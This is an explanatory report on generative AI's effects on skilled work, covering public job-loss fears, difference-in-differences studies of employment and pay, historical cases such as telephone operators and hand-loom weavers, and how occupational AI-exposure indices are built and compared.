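# AI and skilled work: public fear, measured effects on jobs and pay, and who bears the cost

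## Skilled work, tasks and what displacement means

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or speech on request. Newer versions also work as agents, completing jobs with many steps on a computer without a person directing each step. Much of what these systems produce is work that skilled office workers are paid to do, such as reports, contracts, programs and translations. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, economists have tried to measure whether the technology reduces these workers' employment or pay.

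People make two separate complaints about AI. One is that it takes skilled work. In the United States, 27% of workers now worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year, according to the Gallup poll *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026). The other is that AI takes the paid work people live on, such as writing reports, and leaves them the work they would gladly hand over, such as laundry.

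The two complaints need different evidence. To find out whether AI takes skilled work, researchers have to count jobs, hours and pay, and compare them with what they would have been without AI. To find out whether it takes the wrong work, they have to look at which tasks people pass to AI at work and at home, which they keep, and which they would have liked to keep. The answers can differ. For example, a law office might keep every employee on full pay while AI does the research they enjoyed and they spend the day checking its output, a change that would not show up in employment figures.

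### Tasks, occupations and the paralegal

A task is one piece of work, and an occupation is the set of tasks that a job title covers. For example, the tasks of a paralegal, who does legal work under a lawyer's supervision, include searching past cases for a precedent, drafting a contract, checking a court filing for errors, and phoning a client about a missing document.

A job title is only a rough guide to the tasks a worker does. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed American workers the ten most important tasks for their occupation, taken from O*NET, a government database of job content, and asked which ones they did. On average, workers said they did 4.7 of the ten. Two paralegals may therefore spend their weeks quite differently, and software that is very good at legal research would affect one of them much more than the other.

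"Skilled work" covers both knowledge work and the skilled trades. Knowledge work is paid work done mainly with information, such as that of paralegals, programmers, accountants and translators. The skilled trades are manual occupations that need long practical training, such as electrician, plumber or welder. The present worry centres on knowledge work because of how generative AI learns. Older software handled tasks that a programmer could write down as explicit rules, like working out a payroll. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the research, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) explain that generative AI picks up implicit rules from very large amounts of data, so it can be used for mental work that earlier automation could not do.

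AI is a substitute when it does the work in place of a person, and a complement when it makes that person's remaining work worth more. The review's examples are the self-checkout machine, which replaces cashiers, and the autopilot, which makes the pilot more valuable. AI can be both in a paralegal's job. For any single task, the firm picks whichever is cheaper, the person or the software, so the two compete. But the tasks depend on each other, so a well-researched filing is of little use if nobody has checked it. If research becomes nearly free, the office may take on more cases, need more checking, and value a careful checker more highly. If the caseload stays the same, the office needs fewer paralegals.

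### The forms a loss can take

Displacement means that a person loses work, or does not get hired, because AI does tasks for which an employer or client would have paid that person. That covers a good deal more than layoffs. For paralegals it could take any of these forms:

- The firm dismisses a paralegal.
- A paralegal retires, and the firm never advertises the post.
- The firm keeps its paralegals and cuts their hours.
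- Pay falls, or rises more slowly than it would have. This can happen with every job intact, if AI does the part that took years to learn and many more applicants can now manage the rest.
- A freelance paralegal stays busy but gets less for each document.

Statistics capture some forms of displacement better than others. Survey researchers can interview dismissed workers and record when they lost their jobs. When a firm never advertises a post, the person who would have got it does not know, and the loss appears only as a shortfall in hiring. Job counts do not measure cuts to hours, pay or freelance rates.

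Employers' explanations are a weak guide too. A company under pressure to show that it uses AI has a motive to attribute its layoffs to AI, and that explanation is more flattering to a chief executive than admitting to hiring too many people after the pandemic, according to an analysis from the American think tank Brookings. The word "because" makes the definition hard to apply, since saying that AI caused a loss requires knowing what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe directly.

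### Difference-in-differences

Economists usually get around the problem with difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group over the same period. Suppose that in an imaginary city, AI can do much of a paralegal's work but almost none of a dental hygienist's.

| | Jobs in 2022 | Jobs in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegals | 1,000 | 1,010 | +1% |
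| Dental hygienists | 1,000 | 1,050 | +5% |

Paralegal jobs grew by 1%, but if they would otherwise have grown by 5%, as hygienist jobs did, the city would now have 1,050 of them instead of 1,010. The estimated effect is therefore −4 percentage points, or 40 missing jobs, which the growth in paralegal jobs alone would not show. Economists call this a relative employment decline, meaning that the affected jobs have fallen behind the others, whether or not they have fallen in number.

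The estimate depends on the assumption that the two groups would have moved together without AI. Researchers usually test this on the years before the technology arrived. If paralegal jobs had already been growing four points slower than hygienist jobs over the previous three years, the whole estimate could reflect that earlier trend.

Even if two groups of workers followed similar trends before AI, a later gap between them may have another cause, because something else may affect one group at the same time. For recent American data, the Brookings analysis lists possible causes including over-hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work, and tariffs. It also cites research showing that job advertisements in AI-exposed occupations (those where AI could do or speed up many of the tasks) began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT came out and at about the time interest rates rose.

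The comparison group can also change because of AI. If AI led ten of the city's paralegals to become hygienists, they would count twice, as jobs missing from the top row and as growth in the bottom row. The method measures only the difference between the two occupations, so the result would be zero if AI cut hiring equally in both.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, had an unusually good setting for this kind of comparison. Between 1920 and 1940 the American telephone company AT&T replaced human operators with dial equipment across more than half of the national network, one city at a time, so cities that still had operators could stand in for what would have happened elsewhere. In the decades before the change, young women's employment, marriage and school enrolment had followed similar paths in both sets of cities. (ChatGPT, by contrast, reached every American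 city on the same day, which is one reason why researchers on AI mostly have to compare occupations.)

After a city switched to dialling, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80%. Their overall employment rate did not fall, because growth in secretarial and restaurant work absorbed the women who would otherwise have become operators. This growth offset less of the loss in manufacturing cities and where the Depression had cut demand. Women who were already operators fared worse. Feigenbaum and Gross traced them from one census to the next and found that, ten years later, those in cities that had switched were less likely to be working, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations.

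### The hand-loom weavers

English weavers had less to fall back on. From the 1780s new machines spun yarn so cheaply that demand rose sharply for people to weave it on hand looms, mostly at home, and by the early nineteenth century a weaver earned two or three times a labourer's wage, according to the economic historian Allen (2016) in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*. Weavers' average weekly earnings then fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830, according to Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. The cotton industry had grown from about 1% of British GDP in the early 1780s to 7 or 8% by 1811–13, and the number of hand-loom weavers rose from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820. Weavers lost income because manufacturers paid less for each piece of cloth, which would not have been visible in a count of jobs. By the middle of the century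 a building labourer earned three to four times as much as a hand weaver. Acemoglu and Johnson think that the gains from industry spread widely only after about 1850, when a weaver who had been 25 in 1806 would have been 69.

Some weavers stayed in the trade because they valued their independence over factory discipline, but Acemoglu and Johnson give more weight to the lack of other work, since cotton factories took on few extra workers before the 1820s and no other industry was booming. They link the collapse in pay to the power loom, but the dates don't quite fit. In 1820 Britain had about 14,150 power looms and 240,000 hand weavers, and the early machines were hardly faster than a good weaver. Part of the early fall in pay probably came from newcomers crowding into a trade that was easy to learn, and from the end of the Napoleonic Wars boom. The power loom better explains why pay never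 recovered.

### AI at work in late 2026

Current AI systems can search and summarise documents, draft reports and contracts, write software and analyse data, and as agents they can do several of these tasks in sequence. People use them for a narrower range of tasks at work, and most of the good figures on this use are American. Bick and colleagues pooled four surveys from August 2025 to May 2026 and calculated, for each task, what share of the workers who do it use generative AI for it. The highest shares were about 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information and for preparing research reports. Nobody in the sample used it for driving trucks or inspecting electrical systems for defects.

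AI use differs widely between two of the paralegal's tasks. Among workers who research laws and precedents, 50.1% use AI for that task, compared with 7.9% of those who check documents for accuracy or compliance. These figures cover everyone who does the task, whatever their job title. Bick and colleagues suspect that regulation, privacy and liability limit the use of AI for checking, so the low figure is weak evidence about what the software could do.

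The share of American workers who use generative AI for their job rose from 33% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45% in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026). Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a higher figure of 53% for August 2026, but it covers AI of any kind and counts people who use it only a few times a year. Daily use is 16% overall, 44% in technology and 24% in professional services. However, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) notes one recent survey in which use at work fell.

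All of these figures come from surveys of people who have jobs. They leave out AI that workers do not notice inside other software, and they cannot include work that a company has moved entirely to AI, because no employee is left to report it.

Generative AI still accounted for only 6.3% of all American work hours in May 2026 and saved an estimated 2.2%, according to Nordqvist (2026), *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, which draws on the same survey series. Frequent users told Gallup they now spend less time searching and writing, though most noticed no change in how much they collaborate or in the mental effort of the job, according to Kemp (2026), *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*. In organisations that have adopted AI, 65% of employees told Gallup in May that it had helped their productivity, and 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed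 how work gets done there.

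## What people fear and how those fears form

In 2026 Gallup polls, 79% of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years, and 18% of American employees thought their own job was likely to be eliminated within five. These figures are compatible because the questions differed in scope and time span.

### Jobs in general and one's own job

Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, asks people to look furthest ahead. Its question begins "Thinking about the U.S. over the next 20 years" and asks whether AI will lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference, with "not sure" also an option. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share choosing fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026, while the share choosing more jobs stayed at 5%.

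Expectations worsened most among young adults. In 2024, 61% of people under 30 expected fewer jobs, a lower share than among people aged 30 to 64. By 2026 the share had risen to 73%, and the gap had closed. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, reports a rise from 62% to 75% in a single year for the same age group. The share also rose among people aged 45 to 59, from 75% to 84%.

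Public fear of AI is more about jobs than about the economy as a whole. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an online poll of more than 7,300 American adults by the research firm CivicScience in October 2026. Subtracting negative answers from positive ones gave a score of +10 for the idea that AI will speed up economic growth and −30.4 for the idea that it will create more jobs.

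Fewer people report concern when a poll asks about their own job than when it asks about their household or people in general. In Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), 53% worried that AI could cost them or someone they live with a job, and 37% did not. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 18% thought their own job was likely to be eliminated, up from 15% a year earlier (Fortune, 2026), though that question covered robots and automation as well as AI. *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* (Makridis, 2026) found that only about 3 to 4% of workers called the loss "very likely" in most waves of a Gallup panel. *New Poll Finds 7 in 10 Americans Fear AI Job Loss* (Ticong, 2025) describes an older Reuters/Ipsos poll that asked about people in general.

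| What people expect or fear | Source | Who answered | Time span | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs | Gallup | Adults, 2026 | 10 years | 79% |
| AI will lead to fewer US jobs | McClain and Park | 3,488 adults, June 2026 | 20 years | 71% |
| AI will put people out of work permanently | Ticong | 4,446 adults, August 2025 | None given | 71% |
| AI could put someone in the household out of work | Reuters | 4,531 adults, June 2026 | None given | 53% |
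| Technology could make own job obsolete | Saad | Workers, 2026 | None given | 27% |
| Own job very or somewhat likely to go | Kemp | 23,717 employees, February 2026 | 5 years | 18% |

Arithmetic explains part of why more people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than expect to lose their own. If AI removed one job in twenty, everyone who expected fewer jobs would be right, and so would nearly everyone who expected to keep their own. A household may also have two or three workers, so it has more jobs to lose than one person does.

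Fear for one's own job used to be concentrated among people without a degree. Gallup found that by August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out, workers with degrees were about as worried. This change fits the shift in what software can do, from routine tasks towards knowledge work.

### Other countries

Pew also polled 37 countries for a report published in September (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). The Russian news agency APN relayed the country figures in *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026). The share of people expecting fewer jobs was highest in Australia and South Korea, at 76%, followed by the United States at 71%. It was 61% in Britain and Canada and 60% in France. Nigeria was the only country where slightly more people expected AI to create jobs (27%) than to destroy them (26%). Southern (2026) noted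 in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* that people in high-income countries were generally more likely to expect losses than people in middle-income countries.

Another international survey, reported in The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions*, found almost the opposite pattern. Net concern about AI-driven job losses was highest in the Philippines (+61) and India (+40) and lowest in Estonia (−45) and Sweden (−44). It was −20 in high-income countries as a group and +7 in low-income countries. The most likely explanation is that Pew asked for a prediction, while this survey measured worry. Swedes may well expect AI to eliminate jobs without being very afraid of it, if they could cope with losing theirs. In the same survey, financially insecure people were more likely to see AI as a threat to their jobs, which supports this explanation.

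### The public and AI experts

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compares the American public's answers from August 2024 with answers to the same questions from about 1,000 people in the United States who work on AI and had presented or published at AI conferences. Among the public, 64% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years, compared with 39% of the experts. A third of the experts expected little difference and 19% expected more jobs. The gap was wider on how people do their jobs, with 73% of experts and 23% of the public expecting AI to have a positive effect.

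However, the experts weren't more optimistic about every occupation. They were much more likely than the public to expect fewer truck drivers (62% against 33%) and fewer lawyers (38% against 23%). The public was more pessimistic about teachers, and the two groups had almost the same expectations for cashiers and journalists.

These experts know what AI systems can do, but forecasting employment takes more than that. Their answers also predate AI agents that can finish a day's programming work. The public has grown seven points more pessimistic since the experts answered, so the experts' views may have changed too.

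### Asking 25,000 workers for a number

In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked American workers to estimate the probability, from 0 to 100%, that they would lose their job to generative AI within the next two years. Most polls offer only a few answers to choose from. They surveyed 25,146 people in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026, of whom roughly 7,500 used generative AI at work.

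The average answer was 20%. People who used AI at work gave 25% on average, and those who did not gave 18%. The 18% comes from a single survey wave, because until March 2026 the researchers asked only AI users this question.

A worried minority pulls up the averages, so a typical worker is much calmer than the averages suggest. While 53% of non-users and 40% of users put their risk below 5%, about a tenth of users put it above 50%.

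A mean of 20% is also very high compared with the chance workers see of losing their job for any reason. In a 2024 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, they put that chance at 13% over one year, or about 24% over two. Taken literally, the two surveys imply that AI accounts for most of the job loss Americans expect, but it is more likely that people do not calculate when they answer such questions and that a question mentioning AI makes them think of it. Differences between groups in the AI survey are therefore more informative than the overall figure.

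People who use AI more at work tend to fear it more. Users who spent ten more hours a week with it put their risk 3.2 percentage points higher, even when Hartley and colleagues compared people in the same broad occupational group and of similar age, sex, race and education. The relationship is clear but modest, given that the median user spends five hours a week with the software. Workers in occupations more exposed to AI also gave higher estimates of their risk, 21% against 16% for workers in less exposed occupations.

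Fear also varies with how people use AI. Among users with above-median fear, 16.9% used AI for programming and 33.9% for writing, compared with 12.8% and 48.5% among less fearful users. Hartley and colleagues suggest that someone who uses AI to polish a draft experiences it as a complement, while someone who watches it write working code sees it do the central task of their job.

The survey's figures by occupation support this only in part. Software developers who used AI put their risk at 26%. Lawyers use AI heavily for writing, as do secretaries and administrative assistants, but lawyers put their risk at 11% and the secretaries and assistants put theirs at 28%. The survey reached only 26 people in that last group. AI helps lawyers with drafting, but writing is much of a secretary's job, so whether people feel threatened doesn't depend only on the task they use AI for.

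### Testing the fears against job data

Hartley and colleagues then checked whether exposed occupations had in fact lost ground. They used difference-in-differences, but instead of comparing an affected group with an unaffected one, they gave every occupation a dose of AI according to how exposed its tasks are:

$$y_{ot} = \alpha_o + \delta_t + \beta\,(D_o \times \text{Post}_t) + \varepsilon_{ot}$$

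Here $y_{ot}$ is an outcome for occupation $o$ in month $t$, such as the logarithm of the number of job advertisements. The term $\alpha_o$ removes permanent differences between occupations, and $\delta_t$ removes changes common to all occupations in a given month. $D_o$ is the dose, and $\text{Post}_t$ is 1 from December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, and 0 before. The term $\varepsilon_{ot}$ is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient of interest, $\beta$, measures how much more the outcome changed after ChatGPT in occupations with a higher dose.

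To make the results easier to read, the researchers also converted exposure into predicted AI use, the share of an occupation's workers expected to use AI given its tasks. For each extra ten percentage points of predicted use, job advertisements fell by 2.7% relative to other occupations, and the monthly chance that an employed person became unemployed, which is about 1.1%, rose by 0.14 percentage points. Neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero, and there was no clear effect on people leaving the workforce.

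The study found no clear effect, but this doesn't show that there is none. The data are compatible with a fall in job advertisements of up to about 8% and a rise in the monthly rate of job loss of up to 0.37 percentage points. Hartley and colleagues conclude that they can rule out anything close to the displacement people fear. They can rule out a collapse, but a rise of 0.37 points from a base of 1.1% would be an increase of about a third, which workers in those occupations would notice.

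One version of the test did find an effect. When the researchers replaced their exposure score with one from the AI company Anthropic, which relies largely on records of what people use AI for, job advertisements fell by a statistically significant 11% for each ten points of predicted use. They give this result little weight because firms already trying to cut labour costs may be the ones pushing AI hardest, in which case the cuts would explain the AI use. The objection is fair, but a score based on actual use may also be better at identifying where AI is having an effect, so the result deserves more attention than they give it. Their introduction describes the null results as robust to a different exposure measure, but this is true only of job losses, not of job advertisements.

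### Whether the fears are accurate

The simplest reading is that people fear more harm from AI than it has yet caused. *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* (James and Pendell, 2026) reports that when Gallup asked laid-off Americans in early 2026 to describe in their own words why they had lost their job, 1% named AI or automation as the main cause. Among laid-off workers, 62% hardly ever used AI, compared with 50% of employed workers, so frequent users, who are the most afraid, have so far lost their jobs less often. Most studies of the whole economy up to 2025 also found limited effects.

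Fifty people might know the same dismissed designer, so more people hear about job losses than experience them. This may help explain the mismatch between public fear and measured job losses. In an August 2026 survey that Berkowitz mentions, more than a quarter of young American adults said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had.

The other reading is that people who use the tools see what is coming before it appears in the statistics. Comparing their forecasts with job data can't refute this, because the two cover different periods. The data on job advertisements end in February 2025 and those on job losses in November 2025, whereas a worker who answered in March 2026 was forecasting as far as March 2028. Layoffs may also be the wrong measure, since firms can cut jobs by not filling them. *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026) reported that American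 claims for unemployment benefit stayed below 200,000 for a month in autumn 2026, a run rarely seen since the 1960s. Yet workers put their chance of finding a new job within three months of a layoff at only 46%, close to a record low.

Makridis found that in most Gallup waves from 2023 to early 2026, people who used AI daily or several times a week were more than twice as likely as occasional users to think their job very likely to disappear. The extra fear among frequent users was 6.8 points smaller for those who felt most respected at work, and 11.1 points smaller for those who felt that their organisation cared about their wellbeing. If these fears simply reflected what workers had learned about the software's abilities, their employer's treatment of them should matter less. But employers who treat workers well may also have no plans to cut staff, in which case the workers would be right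 to feel reassured.

Hartley and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish between the two readings. The level of fear looks too high. If the average answer were accurate, one in five American workers would lose a job to AI by early 2028, and the layoff figures to autumn 2026 show no sign of losses on that scale. The ranking of workers by fear is more believable, since workers in exposed occupations and those who have seen AI do their core tasks have some reason to worry more than others. But people who use AI learn which tasks it can do, and much less about whether or when their employer will respond by cutting jobs.

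### What fear changes

Fear can change people's behavior even if the losses they expect never come. Hartley and colleagues cite earlier research in which workers who expected a layoff changed their spending before any layoff happened. Hartley and colleagues did not measure spending themselves, so it remains unknown how much fear of AI in particular has reduced it.

Makridis followed the same workers over time. When they came to think their job was at least somewhat likely to disappear, their engagement fell by 0.20 standard deviations, their burnout rose by 0.18, and they became 4.1 percentage points more likely to be looking for another job. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in temperament, but it does not establish which change came first, and trouble at a company could make its staff both fearful and unhappy.

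Worry about AI and jobs is widespread in both parties, though somewhat more common among Democrats. In the Reuters poll, 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans worried about jobs in their household. Reuters notes that Democrats attract more college graduates, but worry in the same poll was spread fairly evenly across education levels, so education probably explains little of the gap. The parties differ more on AI's risks in general. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call those risks very serious.

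CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) surveyed 2,064 adults in May. Two-thirds thought government policy would not ensure appropriate use of AI, and these people were especially likely to expect job losses. According to Stanford HAI (2026), more Americans fear that federal regulation will not go far enough (41%) than that it will go too far (27%), though over a third were unsure.

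## How jobs are scored for exposure to generative AI

A high exposure score means that AI could do or greatly speed up a large share of an occupation's tasks, not that the job will disappear. Most research on AI and jobs depends on such a score, so how researchers build it can determine what they find. Hartley and colleagues, for example, found no clear fall in job advertisements with one score and an 11% fall with another.

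### The half-the-time test

The best-known scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study by four researchers, three of them at OpenAI. They started with the O*NET database, which then listed 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. For each task, they asked whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would let a person finish in half the time or less at equal quality. They counted quality as equal if whoever received the work would not notice or care that AI had helped.

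Raters gave each task one of three labels:

- E0 means no exposure, because AI saves little or no time or makes the result worse.
- E1 means that a chatbot such as ChatGPT could halve the time on its own.
- E2 means that the chatbot alone could not, but that extra software built on top of the model could. Tasks that need AI to handle images also count as E2.

Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because raters could apply it easily, and set it high because they guessed that real time savings would be smaller than estimated. They labelled many activities themselves, hired annotators who had already reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, and separately had GPT-4 label every task.

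If $E1$ and $E2$ are the shares of an occupation's tasks with those labels, its three scores are:

$$\alpha = E1 \qquad \beta = E1 + 0.5 \times E2 \qquad \zeta = E1 + E2$$

Alpha counts only the tasks a chatbot can do unaided, and zeta adds the tasks that extra software might make possible (E2). Beta, which most later studies use, gives E2 tasks half weight because somebody still has to pay for the software. By the human ratings, the average occupation has an alpha of 0.14, a beta of 0.30 and a zeta of 0.46. Using beta, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% in occupations with more than half exposed.

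### From possible use to recorded use

Beta measures what AI could do. Anthropic built a second measure, observed exposure, which counts a task only if people are on record using its model Claude for it at work. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, write out the score for a single task $i$:

$$r_i = \mathbf{1}\{\text{use}_i \ge 100\} \times \mathbf{1}\{\beta_i \ge 0.5\} \times a_i$$

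The first two terms equal 1 if their condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A task scores zero unless it appears at least 100 times in the usage data and Eloundou and colleagues rated it E1 or E2. The last term, $a_i$, ranges from 0.5 if people only use AI to help with the task to 1 if they hand it over entirely.

Suppose a paralegal has ten tasks that take equal time, four of them E1, three E2 and three E0. People are on record handing two tasks to Claude and getting its help with two more. Each task adds the following to the four scores:

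| Tasks | Label | Recorded use | Alpha | Beta | Zeta | Observed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | E1 | Automated | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | E1 | Assisted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | E1 | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | E2 | Assisted | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | E2 | None | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | E0 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total divided by ten | | | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The same job is 30%, 40%, 55% or 70% exposed, depending on the measure. Tasks do not take equal time, so Anthropic weights each one by its estimated share of the working day.

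Real occupations show a similar gap between theoretical and observed exposure. In computer and mathematical jobs, Anthropic puts theoretical exposure at 94% of tasks and observed exposure at 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, and data entry keyers are at 67%. About 30% of American workers have an observed exposure of zero, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics.

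AI may be able to do a task without being used for it. Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic had not seen Claude used for it. Laws, requirements to check the output and missing software can all slow adoption. Observed exposure also covers only one company's customers. It misses lawyers' use of a specialised legal product or a rival's chatbot, so it is better read as a minimum than as an estimate of all AI use.

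### The ILO and European Commission indices

O*NET describes American jobs, and a bookkeeper in Hanoi may do different tasks from one in Ohio. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, therefore uses an international list of 436 occupations. To score them for *Generative AI and Jobs* (2025), Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues started with a more detailed Polish list of nearly 30,000 tasks and surveyed 1,640 people working in Poland. Each person rated how far AI could automate tasks from their own broad occupational group, which produced scores between 0 and 1 for 2,861 tasks.

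Experts then reviewed 608 of these tasks and often disagreed with the workers. Workers gave a welding task 0.43, while experts gave it 0.05. Drawing up a household budget got an average of 0.37 from workers and 0.64 from experts. The researchers had two AI models weigh each pair of scores and propose a final one, which matched the experts' score for both of these tasks. They then had an AI model predict scores for the international list, using the scored tasks as examples, and checked the largest changes from their 2023 index by hand.

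The ILO index also measures how much exposure varies between tasks within a job. Gmyrek and colleagues sort exposed occupations into four gradients using the mean task score $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures how far task scores spread around the mean. An occupation is in the top gradient if $\mu \ge 0.6$ and $\mu - \sigma \ge 0.5$, so nearly all its tasks score high. Data entry clerks are in this gradient, with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.03. Gradient 3 covers means from 0.5 up to 0.6. It includes receptionists, whose mean is 0.57. Their standard deviation is 0.17 because AI handles some of their tasks well and others less well. Occupations in the two lower gradients have means below 0.5 but still include some tasks that score above it.

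The method counts a task that fills the day the same as one that comes up once a month, because the international list does not record how much time each task takes up.

*Revisiting the occupational impact of AI in the generative AI era* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, scores occupations using 352 benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare AI systems. It does not ask anyone whether AI can do a task. It weights each benchmark by how much research it attracts and links the benchmarks to 14 cognitive abilities, the abilities to 108 work tasks, and the tasks to 127 occupations. For example, more research on reading tests would raise the score for comprehension, which would raise the score for handling written documents, and then the score for every occupation in proportion to how much of that work it involves.

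This lets the researchers follow exposure from 2008 to 2024. They found that it rose exponentially in every category of occupation, with skilled occupations ahead of elementary ones such as cleaning. But research activity can be a poor measure of AI's ability, since researchers may publish heavily on a problem because AI is still bad at it.

### Who scores high

Exposure generally rises with pay and education. Anthropic used survey data from just before ChatGPT's release to compare the most exposed quarter of American workers with the 30% who had no observed exposure. The exposed group earned 47% more on average, and 17.4% of them had a graduate degree, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed group. The exposed workers were also 16 percentage points more likely to be women. Mouchel and colleagues used the 2023 beta scores to calculate an average exposure of 0.18 for the lowest-paid fifth of American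 workers and 0.50 for the highest-paid fifth.

Exposure rises with education up to the bachelor's level, then falls slightly. In the human ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, beta averages 0.06 in jobs that need almost no preparation, 0.47 in those that usually need a bachelor's degree, and 0.43 in those that need a master's degree or more. The kind of training also matters, as occupations that people enter through an apprenticeship average only 0.04.

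Some of the highest scores go to jobs outside the well-paid professions. Most of the 13 occupations in the ILO's top gradient are clerical, such as typists, payroll clerks and bookkeeping clerks, but they also include financial analysts and web developers. Translators and software developers are one gradient lower, and graphic designers one below that.

Clerical work also explains much of the difference in exposure between women and men. Gmyrek and colleagues report that in high-income countries, 9.6% of employed women and 3.5% of employed men are in the top exposure gradient. Across all four gradients, the shares are 41% and 28%.

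Worldwide, about one worker in four is in an occupation with some exposure. The share is 34% in high-income countries and 11% in low-income ones, which have fewer clerical, financial and customer service jobs. The ILO's *How might generative AI impact different occupations?* bases its global figures on labour force surveys from more than 140 countries. The figures are upper limits, since poor electricity supply or internet access can prevent workers from using AI even in jobs that suit it.

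Exposure also varies within countries. Dwan-O'Reilly (2026), in *London's workforce exposure to generative artificial intelligence*, applied the ILO scores to Britain and found that 46% of London's workers are in exposed roles, compared with 38% nationally. Many younger Londoners work in exposed digital and professional jobs, including the junior posts where people usually start their careers.

In another British index, from *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), senior managers, professionals and technical staff average the 69th percentile of exposure, and a group combining skilled trades, personal services and sales averages the 29th.

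### Why office work scores high and manual work low

Generative AI can do a whole step of a job without anyone having to build anything when the job's materials and results are already on a screen. For example, O*NET links both casino cashiers and online merchants to the activity of executing sales or other financial transactions, but the cashier handles money in person while the merchant does everything on a computer. Eloundou and colleagues use this pair to show why activities alone are too coarse a guide to exposure.

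The scoring rules that Mouchel and colleagues wrote in 2026 describe an AI agent that can browse the web and use office software but has no physical sensors or machinery. A mostly physical task, such as a repair, therefore gets E0, no matter how well the AI can describe how to do it.

The European Commission uses a different method and gets a similar result. The recent surge of AI research has focused on searching, comprehension, expression and logical reasoning, all of which office work uses heavily. In an earlier version of the method, Dessart, Fernandez Macias and Gomez Gutierrez scored engineers, administrators and teachers high and cleaners and construction labourers low.

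Low scores for manual jobs reflect the limits of generative AI and do not account for robots. Dwan-O'Reilly expects that transport, which has little exposure now, could change faster if computer vision and robotics improve.

### How far the scores agree

Raters can apply the same test to the same task and reach different answers. In the 2023 study, human raters and GPT-4 gave the same label to 65.6% of tasks. They agreed 80.8% of the time on whether a task was E1, but each put only about 15% of tasks in E1, and two raters choosing at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 E1 ratings was just 0.22. When GPT-4 was given two slightly different sets of instructions, its labels matched only 76% of the time.

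Averaging over many tasks removes some of this noise, so the broad ranking of occupations is more stable than the scores for single tasks. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, all nine AI raters placed Britain's two upper skill groups at least 31 percentile points above the two lower ones for exposure.

The half weight on E2 is harder to defend, because it is a choice and no data can show whether it is right. Mouchel and colleagues tested what happens when it changes. They had seven AI models rate every O*NET task again in 2026, giving them recent news and research to consult and telling them to base each label on the part of the task that takes longest. They then counted the Americans in occupations that score above 0.5:

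| Weight on E2 | Workers above 0.5, 2023 labels | Workers above 0.5, 2026 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (alpha) | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| 0.5 (beta) | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| 1 (zeta) | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

The 2023 labels give anywhere from 5.5 million to 74.1 million highly exposed workers, depending on the weight given to E2 tasks, so a count of exposed workers means little unless the weight is reported with it. The range is narrower with the 2026 labels because the new raters put far fewer tasks in E2, between 12% and 24% depending on the model, compared with 41% in 2023.

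Indices also differ on which jobs are exposed. The ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) compares several by how their scores correlate with wages, on a scale from −1 to +1, where a positive number means that higher-paid jobs tend to score as more exposed. Frey and Osborne's influential 2017 index has a correlation of −0.56, so it tends to rate low-paid jobs as most at risk. The correlation is +0.54 for an index by Felten and colleagues and +0.42 for one by Eloundou and colleagues.

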